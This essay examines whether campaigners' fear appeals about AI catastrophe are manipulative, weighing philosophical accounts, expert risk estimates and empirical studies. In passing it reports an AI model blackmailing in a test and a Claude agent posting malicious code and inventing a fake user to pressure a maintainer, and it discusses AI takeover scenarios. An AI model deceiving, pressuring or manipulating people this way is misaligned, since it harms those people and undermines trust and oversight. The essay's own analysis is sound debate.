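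For the second leaflet to be honest, Nora would have to think that everything it leads people to believe, feel and dwell on is warranted. That requires much more than believing in the danger, and she doesn't think all of it is warranted.

### Whose view of the danger counts?

Robert Noggle's 1996 paper supports the definition in the argument. In his metaphor, which Klenk borrows, a manipulator moves someone's "psychological levers" away from the settings that the manipulator thinks are ideal for that person. Manipulation, like lying, then depends on what the speaker believes. A woman who misreads a timetable and tells her friend that the last train leaves at midnight is mistaken, but she hasn't lied. Likewise, somebody who spreads a groundless fear in good faith would be wrong but not manipulative. Claudia Mills agrees, because she thinks a manipulator has to know that his reasons are bad.

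The political theorist Keith Dowding's work supports a more demanding test of sincerity. He sets out ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy, rather than defining manipulation directly, and these conditions forbid people to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A spokesman who thinks the odds are terrible but stopped feeling anything about them years ago would break the second condition whenever he frightened an audience. That seems too strict, because an oncologist who has grown calm through long practice can still be right to alarm a patient.

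Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reject the definition. They hold that manipulation requires the belief or emotion to be actually faulty, whatever the speaker thinks of it. On their view, a campaigner who is badly wrong about AI may be manipulating people even if she is sincere. This fits ordinary usage, since few people would stop calling a cult leader manipulative on learning that he believed his own prophecies.

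The objective view does worse with the opposite case. Suppose a fundraiser privately thinks AI catastrophe is nonsense and frightens donors for the money, but the danger is real. The donors' fear is then warranted, so by this standard he hasn't manipulated them, though most people would say he has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point, and the cases of the cult leader and the fundraiser support her view.

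So a sincere campaigner can cite Noggle in her defence, but she can't claim that the matter is settled. Critics who rely on the objective view can't show that her appeal to fear was manipulative without first arguing about how dangerous AI is.

Klenk thinks both sides focus on the wrong question, because a person can manipulate others by provoking an emotion that everyone agrees is warranted. In one of his cases, a politician makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents. Their anger puts off his own supporters and undecided voters, which helps him. The anger is reasonable, and the politician may know that, but he has still used it as a tool.

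Sincerity is also irrelevant when someone uses pressure to influence others. If Nora tells her brother that she won't speak to him again until he signs a petition, her belief in the danger explains why she made the threat, but it doesn't make the threat a reason to think that AI is dangerous.

### Sincere about the danger, careless about the evidence

On Klenk's negligence account, whether Nora is manipulating her neighbours depends on why she chose her method. Suppose she has forty true facts about AI and builds her leaflet around the one that made them gasp. She isn't manipulating them if she chose that fact because it shows most clearly why she is worried. But if she would have used a picture of a snarling robot just as readily had it worked better, Klenk has grounds to call her a manipulator, even though she believes every word in the leaflet.

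People who believe in the danger often take the care that Klenk asks for, since they usually want others to see why the threat is real. But belief can also weaken that care. The surer Nora is that everyone will die, the less slanting a fact seems to matter by comparison, and she has a stronger motive to do it than someone selling an ordinary product.

Suppose Nora hears that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory and prints the story without checking it. Claudia Mills would not call this manipulation, because Nora doesn't know that the story is a bad reason. Moti Gorin, who defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, might call it manipulation if Nora had decided not to check. Klenk would call it manipulation if she didn't care whether the story was a good reason.

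Klenk comes closest to describing the critics' complaint. Nirit Weiss-Blatt could be right that Jeffrey Ladish made Claude's blackmail sound more spontaneous than it was, even if he sincerely believes in the danger.

Self-deception is a harder case. Perhaps Nora used to have doubts, but stopped reading the sceptics because they sapped her energy. Most of her friends are now campaigners, and her doubts have gone. She sincerely believes the fear is warranted, but partly because she has avoided anything that might change her mind. Klenk complains that the trickery account leaves it unclear whether people can pursue an aim they aren't conscious of. He cites Marcia Baron and Kate Manne for the view that people can manipulate one another unintentionally, or at least unconsciously. If that is right, Nora's own report of her motives isn't enough to establish whether she manipulated anyone.

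Noggle has a partial answer, because he judges Nora by her own standards, including her standards about evidence. If she thinks people should hear the other side before they make up their minds, but designs the leaflet to stop them looking for it, she is trying to put them in a state she regards as faulty, however confident she is about AI.

Outsiders can't easily tell self-deception from honest conviction. The best evidence is probably whether a campaigner publicly corrects a mistake that helps her cause, since doing so shows that she cares about more than the result.

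### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The resignation post that preceded the American protests of October 2026 shows that a person can believe in the danger without being open about a campaign. Its writer, Jacob Coxon, was 27 and worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

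Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than it sounds. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

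Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026) quotes both remarks in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The first is a claim about what Coxon's colleagues believe, so they could check it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk. Lichtenberg reports that two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that some insiders are afraid, but it is weaker evidence for Coxon's deadline because his estimate covered the next ten years and "the end of the decade" was only about four years away.

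Coxon gave up a career in the industry, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. If he did, "gambling with our lives" was not manipulative on Noggle's account. Hanna and Sunstein would need to know whether the companies really are taking such a risk. Klenk would ask why Coxon chose the word "gambling." One respectable reason is to convey that the companies are staking something that belongs to other people.

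On 24 September, Pirate Wires, an online outlet that covers technology and politics, disputed Coxon's account of how he had gone public. It alleged that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, was booking his interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation. The allegation rests on unnamed sources. One of them, who according to Pirate Wires had direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the outlet's summary on the forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

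Even if the allegation is accurate, Coxon's remark about marketing could still be true. The most natural reading is that he was denying the warning was an advert for AI, and a firm that works for the industry's critics would be an odd choice to produce one. His denial about third parties is easier to challenge. It was false if DEY. was already working with him when he made it, and true if the firm became involved later. If the claim about Soares is correct, somebody at DEY. knew about the announcement beforehand, but Coxon did not necessarily tell them.

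### What professional help would change

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Coxon had the firm's help and denied it. He would then have tried to mislead the public about who was behind the warning, and his sincerity about extinction would not excuse that. Being misled could also affect how people weighed the warning. Viewers who saw Coxon on one programme and Soares on another might think they had independently decided to speak up that week, when the same firm had arranged both appearances.

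Without the denial, the charge of trickery would be weak, because interview guests often have publicists and a man who thinks everyone may die has a strong reason to want one.

A defender of the hidden-influence view would care about the secrecy itself. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing people's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it. By that standard, the warning manipulated its audience only if they would have dismissed it had they known about the firm. Many people probably wouldn't have, because they were reacting to what an insider said about two companies.

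It is also doubtful that booked interviews explain much of the post's success. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people, but Lichtenberg gives that figure as views, and one person can view a post several times. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the success of Coxon's post mainly to timing. By September most Americans had turned against new data centres and were more willing to think badly of AI companies. He wrote two weeks before Pirate Wires made its allegation, so he could not take it into account.

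On the pressure account, a publicist makes no difference, because booking an interview puts no pressure on the people who watch it. On the negligence account, a publicist who writes the lines can make a difference, because that affects the content of the warning, whereas booking a studio affects where it appears and who hears it. If a publicist wrote Coxon's lines and cared only about how persuasive they were, the message could be manipulative even though Coxon believed all of it. The Pirate Wires summary mentions only bookings.

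### The claim that doom warnings are a sales pitch

Coxon's remark about marketing was a reply to an old suspicion that people in AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound impressive. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, doesn't think the remark refutes it. He writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that the doomsday talk of Coxon and of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, helps to sell AI "intentional or not". His point is that an AI able to wipe out civilization would also seem able to handle routine work such as email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking to sell shares to the public, and a technology that could cause extinction sounds very valuable.

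Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a harsher version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed stopped work. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry leaders' words about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed.

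Serazio's claim is mainly about the effect of the warnings, so it doesn't conflict with anything Coxon said about his motives. The evidence for it is weak. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 letter. The letter didn't scare investors off, but the enormous improvement in the models over the same period could explain why they invested. His own study of more than seventy AI commercials also gives some reason for doubt. It found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and if dread sold chatbots, one would expect advertisers to use more of it. His argument is more plausible for investors, who are betting on how powerful the technology will become.

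The evidence for Kayser-Bril's charge about motive is ambiguous. Executives who call for a pause and keep building may be cynics, or they may be in the trap Coxon described, in which each company fears that a rival will pull ahead if it stops. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than made a secret agreement. But the story hasn't always worked in their favour, since fear of catastrophe also led to SB 1047, a bill that would have made large AI companies liable for harm.

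Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco firms, which cast doubt on the evidence against cigarettes, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of disaster. The comparison partly helps the other side, because companies normally profit from making their products sound safe. A company that calls its product deadly seems to be speaking against its own interest, and people usually find such statements more believable. Kayser-Bril answers that talk of danger still serves the companies, because it makes their executives look like the only people who can control the systems. That may be true of an executive who wants voluntary rules, but it doesn't explain Coxon well, who said that the companies shouldn't decide alone, or Hubinger, who admitted publicly that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

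Any true warning about a powerful technology suggests that it is powerful, and speakers can take advantage of this unavoidable effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. An executive who brings up extinction to raise the share price does something similar. On Noggle's account, the executive manipulates nobody if he believes what he says. Klenk has grounds to disagree if the executive would have said anything that raised the price, and Klenk's verdict seems better here.

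Financial interests can also distort what people believe. Someone whose fortune depends on AI being powerful may sincerely overrate both its usefulness and its danger. Campaign groups have a financial interest too, since their donations depend on people staying worried.

These are good reasons to check what such people say, but they don't show that it is false. A roofer who knocks on the door to say the chimney is about to fall probably wants the work. A sensible householder will have someone else look before paying him, but she won't conclude from his motive that the chimney is sound. For AI, the obvious people to ask are researchers outside the companies. They made up most of the 2024 survey, and many of those who answered it took the risk of extinction seriously.

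## When is fear of AI catastrophe fitting?

On Jason Hanna's view of manipulation, an honest appeal to fear has to produce fear that suits the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Philosophers of emotion call such fear fitting. An emotion is fitting if its object has the feature the emotion presents it as having, to about the degree felt. Fear presents its object as dangerous. A child's fear of a monster under her bed isn't fitting, because there is no monster. A walker's terror of a grass snake isn't fitting either, because the snake is harmless.

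*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) starts from the idea that danger is a probability of harm to something of value. If so, a danger can be real even when the harm never comes. A man who survives Russian roulette was right to be afraid. Likewise, humanity's survival to 2036 would not by itself prove that people who feared AI in 2026 were wrong.

Fear can also fit the evidence when the danger isn't real. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off at night has good grounds for fear even if the cause turns out to be burnt toast. Nobody can yet check how the development of AI will end, so we can ask campaigners only for fear that fits the evidence.

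### Fitting, useful and permissible fear

The climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019, "I want you to panic." Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, points out that such a demand can mean several things. Thunberg might have meant that climate change is dangerous enough for panic to fit, that people would act faster if they panicked, or that a decent person would panic. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a scuba diver may be in enough danger for panic to fit, but panicking makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely.

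The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke, which can be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Yao argues that some moral judgements of an emotion don't commit this fallacy, so whether an emotion fits may not be entirely separate from whether it is right to feel it. The distinction is clear enough in the case of AI, though. A critic who says that it is cruel to frighten teenagers about extinction may be right, but the cruelty doesn't affect how dangerous AI is, so it doesn't show that the fear is unfitting.

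Campaigners can also mistake the usefulness of fear for evidence that it is fitting. Perhaps governments will sign a treaty only if voters are terrified. That would be a reason to want voters terrified, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI is dangerous. It would also give campaigners a motive to spread more fear than the evidence supports, which counts as manipulation on Noggle's trickery account.

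People need not spend their days feeling a fear just because it is fitting. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines a lottery that a person has entered against her will. The organisers draw one slip from a thousand, and if it has her name on it, she loses her most prized possessions and spends three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting, even if there are 100,000 slips. But ordinary life contains a vast number of bad possibilities at least that likely, and anyone who felt all the anxiety that fits them would be miserable. Fritz concludes that fitting anxiety and prudent anxiety are almost always in conflict. So a person who agrees with a campaigner about the danger can still reasonably choose not to think about it at bedtime.

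### What fear has to match

How much fear is fitting depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. It may also depend on how soon the harm could come and whether anyone can control it. Aristotle discusses most of these factors in the *Rhetoric* when he explains how a speaker can frighten an audience.

Extinction is about as bad as a harm can be, and it is irreversible. Aristotle thought dangers were more frightening when mistakes could not be put right. A permanent loss of human control would also be irreversible, but some people might survive it, so a campaigner who equates it with extinction overstates it.

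Aristotle also observed that people don't fear what is far off. Everybody knows that they will die, he wrote, but they aren't troubled by it because death isn't close at hand. He was describing how people feel, and it is less clear that they are right to feel that way. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Ferguson discusses, thought that people had a duty to make themselves fear for future generations, because the feeling would not come unprompted. On his view, people who are calm about a catastrophe sixty years away may be misjudging its importance. Jonas could still accept that distance matters in one way, because a remote danger leaves more time to act.

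*Fear beyond danger* argues that fear responds to what is unsafe, which depends partly on whether the person has the situation under control. A tourist has more to fear from a cobra than an experienced snake handler does. Someone watching a campaign advert can control almost nothing about AI, while a few governments acting together might control a great deal. An advert that shows only the viewer's helplessness leaves out what governments could do together, which the campaigners themselves see as grounds for hope.

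Aristotle argues that fear requires some hope, since fear "sets us thinking what can be done", which nobody does when things are hopeless. This is a good reply to the idea that a frightened person has stopped reasoning. Someone who hears a noise downstairs at night may think harder than usual about her options.

But she may think hard about how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Cass Sunstein called this habit "probability neglect" and argued that people fall into it when a possible outcome stirs strong feelings. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. A typical person offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the offers were $1 and $18. People can evidently take account of probability,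 but they do it badly when the outcome frightens them.

People are likely to neglect probability when they think about extinction. A person who watches a film about the death of everyone she loves may be about as afraid whether she thinks the chance of it happening is one in ten or one in ten thousand. If so, her fear doesn't fit the risk in at least one of those cases.

### How likely do informed people think it is?

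Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc stresses that this was a personal estimate. Maxwell (2026) adds in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger thought current risks were low. That qualification matters because it places most of the danger in systems that nobody has built yet.

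Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, thinks the danger is closer. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks" even in the next six to twelve months.

Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The headline is more definite than the remark, which is also consistent with an estimate of 5 percent. He added that the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*,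 quotes a higher figure from the lectures, "maybe 20 percent" within a year. The two figures needn't conflict, because the higher one also covered people who die or lose their normal lives through collateral damage.

None of these is an estimate of extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A campaigner who presented his 20 percent as the chance of extinction would be misquoting him.

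Other informed people give far lower estimates. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01 percent, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

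Those forecasts are serious evidence against Hubinger's, but they are old for this subject. The superforecasters also thought an AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI systems did. Someone can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right about extinction, because extinction depends on whether developers can keep control of AI. But faster progress leaves developers less time to learn how to do that.

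### One advert at three levels of risk

A hypothetical advert shows a woman of 45 in a hospital waiting room while a voice says, "Over the next ten years, AI is more likely to kill you than everything else put together." Whether this is true depends on which expert is right about the risk from AI.

Suppose the chance of extinction over ten years is 10 percent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and the yearly risk stays the same. If *r* is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives a yearly risk of about 1.05 percent. This is slightly more than a tenth of the ten-year risk because people can die in a later year only if they survive the earlier ones.

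Roughly 0.4 percent of Americans aged 45 to 54 die each year. The risk is higher for men and people in poor health and lower for healthy women, but the figure is good enough for comparison.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Average chance per year | Compared with all her other risks | The advert's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | More than twice as large | True |
| 1% | 0.1% | About a quarter as large | False |
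| 0.01% | 0.001% | About 1/400 as large | Wildly false |

If the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, strong fear is fitting. The woman would be right to take AI at least as seriously as a worrying result from a medical scan, and an advert that left her calm would have failed to convey something important.

If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the advert is false, but fear can still be fitting. A yearly risk of one in a thousand is about eight times an average American's risk of dying on the road. An honest advert could include that comparison, and it would probably be less frightening than the waiting room.

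At 0.01 percent, the yearly risk is one in 100,000, less than a tenth of the risk on the road. If Fritz is right, slight anxiety is still fitting. But an advert that keeps someone awake has made them far more afraid than their own danger warrants, and on Hanna's view it has manipulated them even if its makers believed every word.

But extinction would kill everyone else too. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.01 percent chance of it over ten years means roughly 80,000 expected deaths a year, about twice the number on American roads. A government would have good reason to spend money on reducing such a risk. A private person probably doesn't have to feel fear in proportion to the number of people who would die with her, and hardly anyone can. So a campaigner who thinks the chance is low can consistently argue for a treaty, but should appeal to concern and prudence rather than terror.

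The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. If current risks are low, as Hubinger reportedly thinks, the risk is well below 1.05 percent this year and higher in later years. Changing "over the next ten years" to "this year" could therefore make the advert false even according to the estimate that supports it. Christiano, by contrast, thinks a good deal of the danger lies in the next twelve months.

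In Toronto, Christiano made a claim similar to the advert's. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was true "for most people in this room". His claim is weaker than the advert's, because it only requires AI to be a more likely cause of death than any other single cause. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If AI reduced the shares of all other causes proportionally, it would overtake cancer once it had about a one in five chance of killing a given person at some point in her life. Someone who puts the risk near 10 percent for the next year alone could easily believe that AI meets that threshold. Hubinger's estimate for the decade neither establishes this nor rules it out.

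### What a speaker owes the audience when experts disagree

Hubinger's estimate is more than a thousand times LeCun's. A speaker can't cover a gap like that with a phrase like "experts warn".

At a minimum, a speaker who cites a probability should say whose estimate it is, what event it describes and over what period. For example, "An Anthropic researcher thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" includes all three. The speaker should also make clear that other informed people think the chance is far smaller. A thirty-second advert can do this by saying "some researchers" instead of "researchers", while a half-hour talk can discuss the views of a skeptic such as Yann LeCun.

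A campaign can mention the sceptics without giving people an excuse to relax, though campaigners may argue otherwise. Someone who mostly sides with the sceptics still has reason to worry, as long as she takes the other side at all seriously. Suppose a viewer can't tell who is right, so she gives Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent a one in five chance of being right and LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent a four in five chance. Her own estimate should then be about 2 percent, nearly all of which comes from Hubinger's figure.

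A sceptic can object that the first step divides belief by the number of thinkers on each side, when it should depend on the quality of their arguments. If every alarming estimate were given a one in five chance of being right, people would have to live in fear of every prophet with a following. The objection therefore depends on whether Hubinger and Christiano have earned that much trust. They know the systems well, and between about 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of a similarly terrible outcome. One in five therefore doesn't seem too high, but a viewer can only judge this if she knows that there are two sides.

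Wilkins thinks Christiano's conduct counts against his warning. He suggests that someone who believed it would be "ripping the wires out of the walls" rather than sitting on OpenAI's board. This is a weak test of belief, because people who think an organisation is dangerous may join its board to change it. Christiano has also said publicly that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

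### Do frightening messages work?

Fear appeals are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people believe or do. In the largest analysis of them (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with about 27,000 participants and compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 61 percent of it. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do, and they found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

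Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and other health psychologists think this conclusion is too optimistic. They favour a theory that people who feel threatened and see no effective way to respond protect themselves by denying or ignoring the message. Testing this properly requires experiments that vary the threat and the available remedy separately and measure what people do. In an earlier analysis of the few experiments that had done this, Peters and colleagues found that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people were confident that they could act. Much of the other evidence concerns attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

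The dispute matters for AI because a voter can't stop the training of a large model the way a smoker can stop buying cigarettes. If the critics are right, a warning that offers people nothing to do will mostly produce avoidance, so campaigners who want people to be afraid because fear is useful should want them to be less afraid.

An early experiment on AI specifically gives them some support. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mix of the two, or nothing about AI risk. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk.

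The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent called the risk of an existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause the most, but readers found it less credible than the hopeful article. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well partly because it persuaded people that regulation would work.

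She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. One commenter pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. This problem is worse for anyone asking whether the fear was fitting, because the hopeful article described work that might prevent a catastrophe, which is a good reason to think one less likely. Its readers may have been less afraid because of this evidence rather than the article's tone.

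A newer experiment has a similar limit. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and asked about their views before and after they read a packet of texts. One group of 100 read a "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Hou and colleagues kept the 97 who passed a reading test.

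After one session, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety tests could prevent harm. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the first change and about 37 for the second, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. A very large Bayes factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but the change itself may be modest. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the campaigners' main concern.

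The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing than the change in views on safety testing, because readers answered the same question both times. The safety testing questions differed before and after, so some of that shift may come from the wording. All the comparisons within this group also lack a control group, and readers could probably guess how a packet about doom was meant to change their views.

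Hou and colleagues also gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as by saying that they "think". This language made little or no difference to readers' views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. If so, readers may be responding to reasons. But the Doomsday packet differed from the neutral articles in both substance and tone, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed readers' views.

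### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A fear can be fitting and still take up attention that other dangers deserve. Lennard makes this charge against the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026, including Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. She finds the timing suspicious because their warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

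In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants, on how news headlines affect people's worries about AI. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them much more overall.

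This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that each person has a fixed supply of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. Hou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They asked their Doomsday readers to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and the evidence favoured little or no change in how much these readers blamed developers. If stories about runaway AI led people to excuse companies, we would expect the readers to blame developers less.

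Lennard's own charge is harder to test, because it concerns executives and politicians more than readers. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and an executive who spends one of them on superintelligence doesn't spend it on deepfakes or water use. A survey that shows people a few headlines can't reproduce this trade-off. Campaigners can face it too, as ControlAI showed when it decided to count staff time spent on job losses as a failure.

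Even where there is a real trade-off, it affects how useful the fear is, not whether the fear is fitting. Extinction deserves many of those hearings if the risk over the next decade is 10 percent, but Lennard has a much stronger case if it is 0.01 percent.

### Signs that a fear does not fit

An audience can't check the probability of extinction, but it can notice when a message asks for more fear than its evidence supports.

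One sign is false certainty. A speaker who says that AI "will" kill everyone, but whose only support is the estimates of people who say it "might", claims more certainty than those estimates justify. Yudkowsky and Soares differ because they have published an argument for near-certainty and say that they mean the claim literally. They should still tell their audience that most experts who fear AI are less certain.

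Fear is also unfitting when its imminence is invented, and journalists can invent it as easily as campaigners. Wilkins, a critic of the warnings, opens his article by saying that, according to Christiano, a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". In the remarks Wilkins later quotes, Christiano gave those odds for a world that builds AI as fast and as carelessly as it can. His overall figure for the year was 20 percent. One of the Doomsday excerpts describes a "clock ticking" towards AI as powerful as nuclear weapons but gives no date in that passage. A deadline is fair when someone has grounds for it and states them. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the page for the podcast interview, comes closer to this. It gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, and adds that this assumes nobody slows down.

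The hardest sign to spot is vivid detail used in place of probability, because the detail may be true. In Toronto, Christiano described a test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project and then invented a fake user to pressure its maintainer. The story is memorable, and it is real evidence that current systems sometimes deceive people to reach a goal, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how likely a stronger system is to escape human control altogether. A speaker who tells it as one step in an argument gives people a reason. If he relies on the story alone, his listeners may leave very frightened and no better able to say how likely a catastrophe is.

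## Do appeals to children and parental love give people reasons?

Some parents who hear that AI could kill everyone think first of their own children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped walking when she read AI insiders' warnings of extinction on social media, on her way home from dropping her children off at elementary school. A warning that everyone could die already includes her children. Campaigners often mention children anyway, so people may suspect them of doing it because hardly anyone can think calmly about a threat to a child.

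### How campaigners have used children

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a journalist with a podcast about AI and extinction, to run its public campaigns. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, outlines plans for podcasts that would "tap into humor, parental instinct, and other powerful avenues" and for "emotionally resonant video ads". In it, Sherman describes extinction from AI as "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

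Sherman held the job only briefly. The forum post *dirk's quick takes* relays a tweet by the podcaster Liron Shapira, who said the center had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the danger. Shapira now presents a weekly show with Sherman, The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots*, so he is probably well informed but not neutral.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about a child two years earlier, in a Time article titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". He quoted an email from his partner, who said that her daughter had lost a tooth and that seeing GPT-4's test results on the same day had overwhelmed her. Yudkowsky argued that when insiders watch a daughter lose her first tooth and think she won't get to grow up, a six-month pause is too little to ask for. The anecdote is partly testimony, since readers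 learn from it how seriously some people close to the subject take the danger.

Daniel Roher's baby is at the centre of *The AI Doc*. Ostrovsky (2026), in *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?*, reports that Roher learned his wife was pregnant at about the time he began work on the film. The subject had seemed almost impossibly large, and the baby gave him a way into it. "People love babies!" he told a festival audience. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* finds more anxiety than technological rigour in the film, and Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* calls the attempt to make the subject personal disappointing. MIRI (2026) liked the film enough to urge its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend.

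Roher's remark about babies sounds like an admission of manipulation, and on Klenk's negligence account it might be one. But the pregnancy was real, and his fear apparently was too. The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, thinks the film works only because both were real.

Roher also asks the people he interviews whether they would have a child now. According to thezvi, many of those who fear extinction say no, including Yudkowsky, while nearly all the optimists say there has never been a better time. This gives viewers some evidence, because someone who changes such an important plan probably means what he says about the danger. But the answers also depend on values, which makes them hard to interpret. thezvi takes the danger seriously but sides with the optimists on this question, because he thinks a short life is far better for a child than none.

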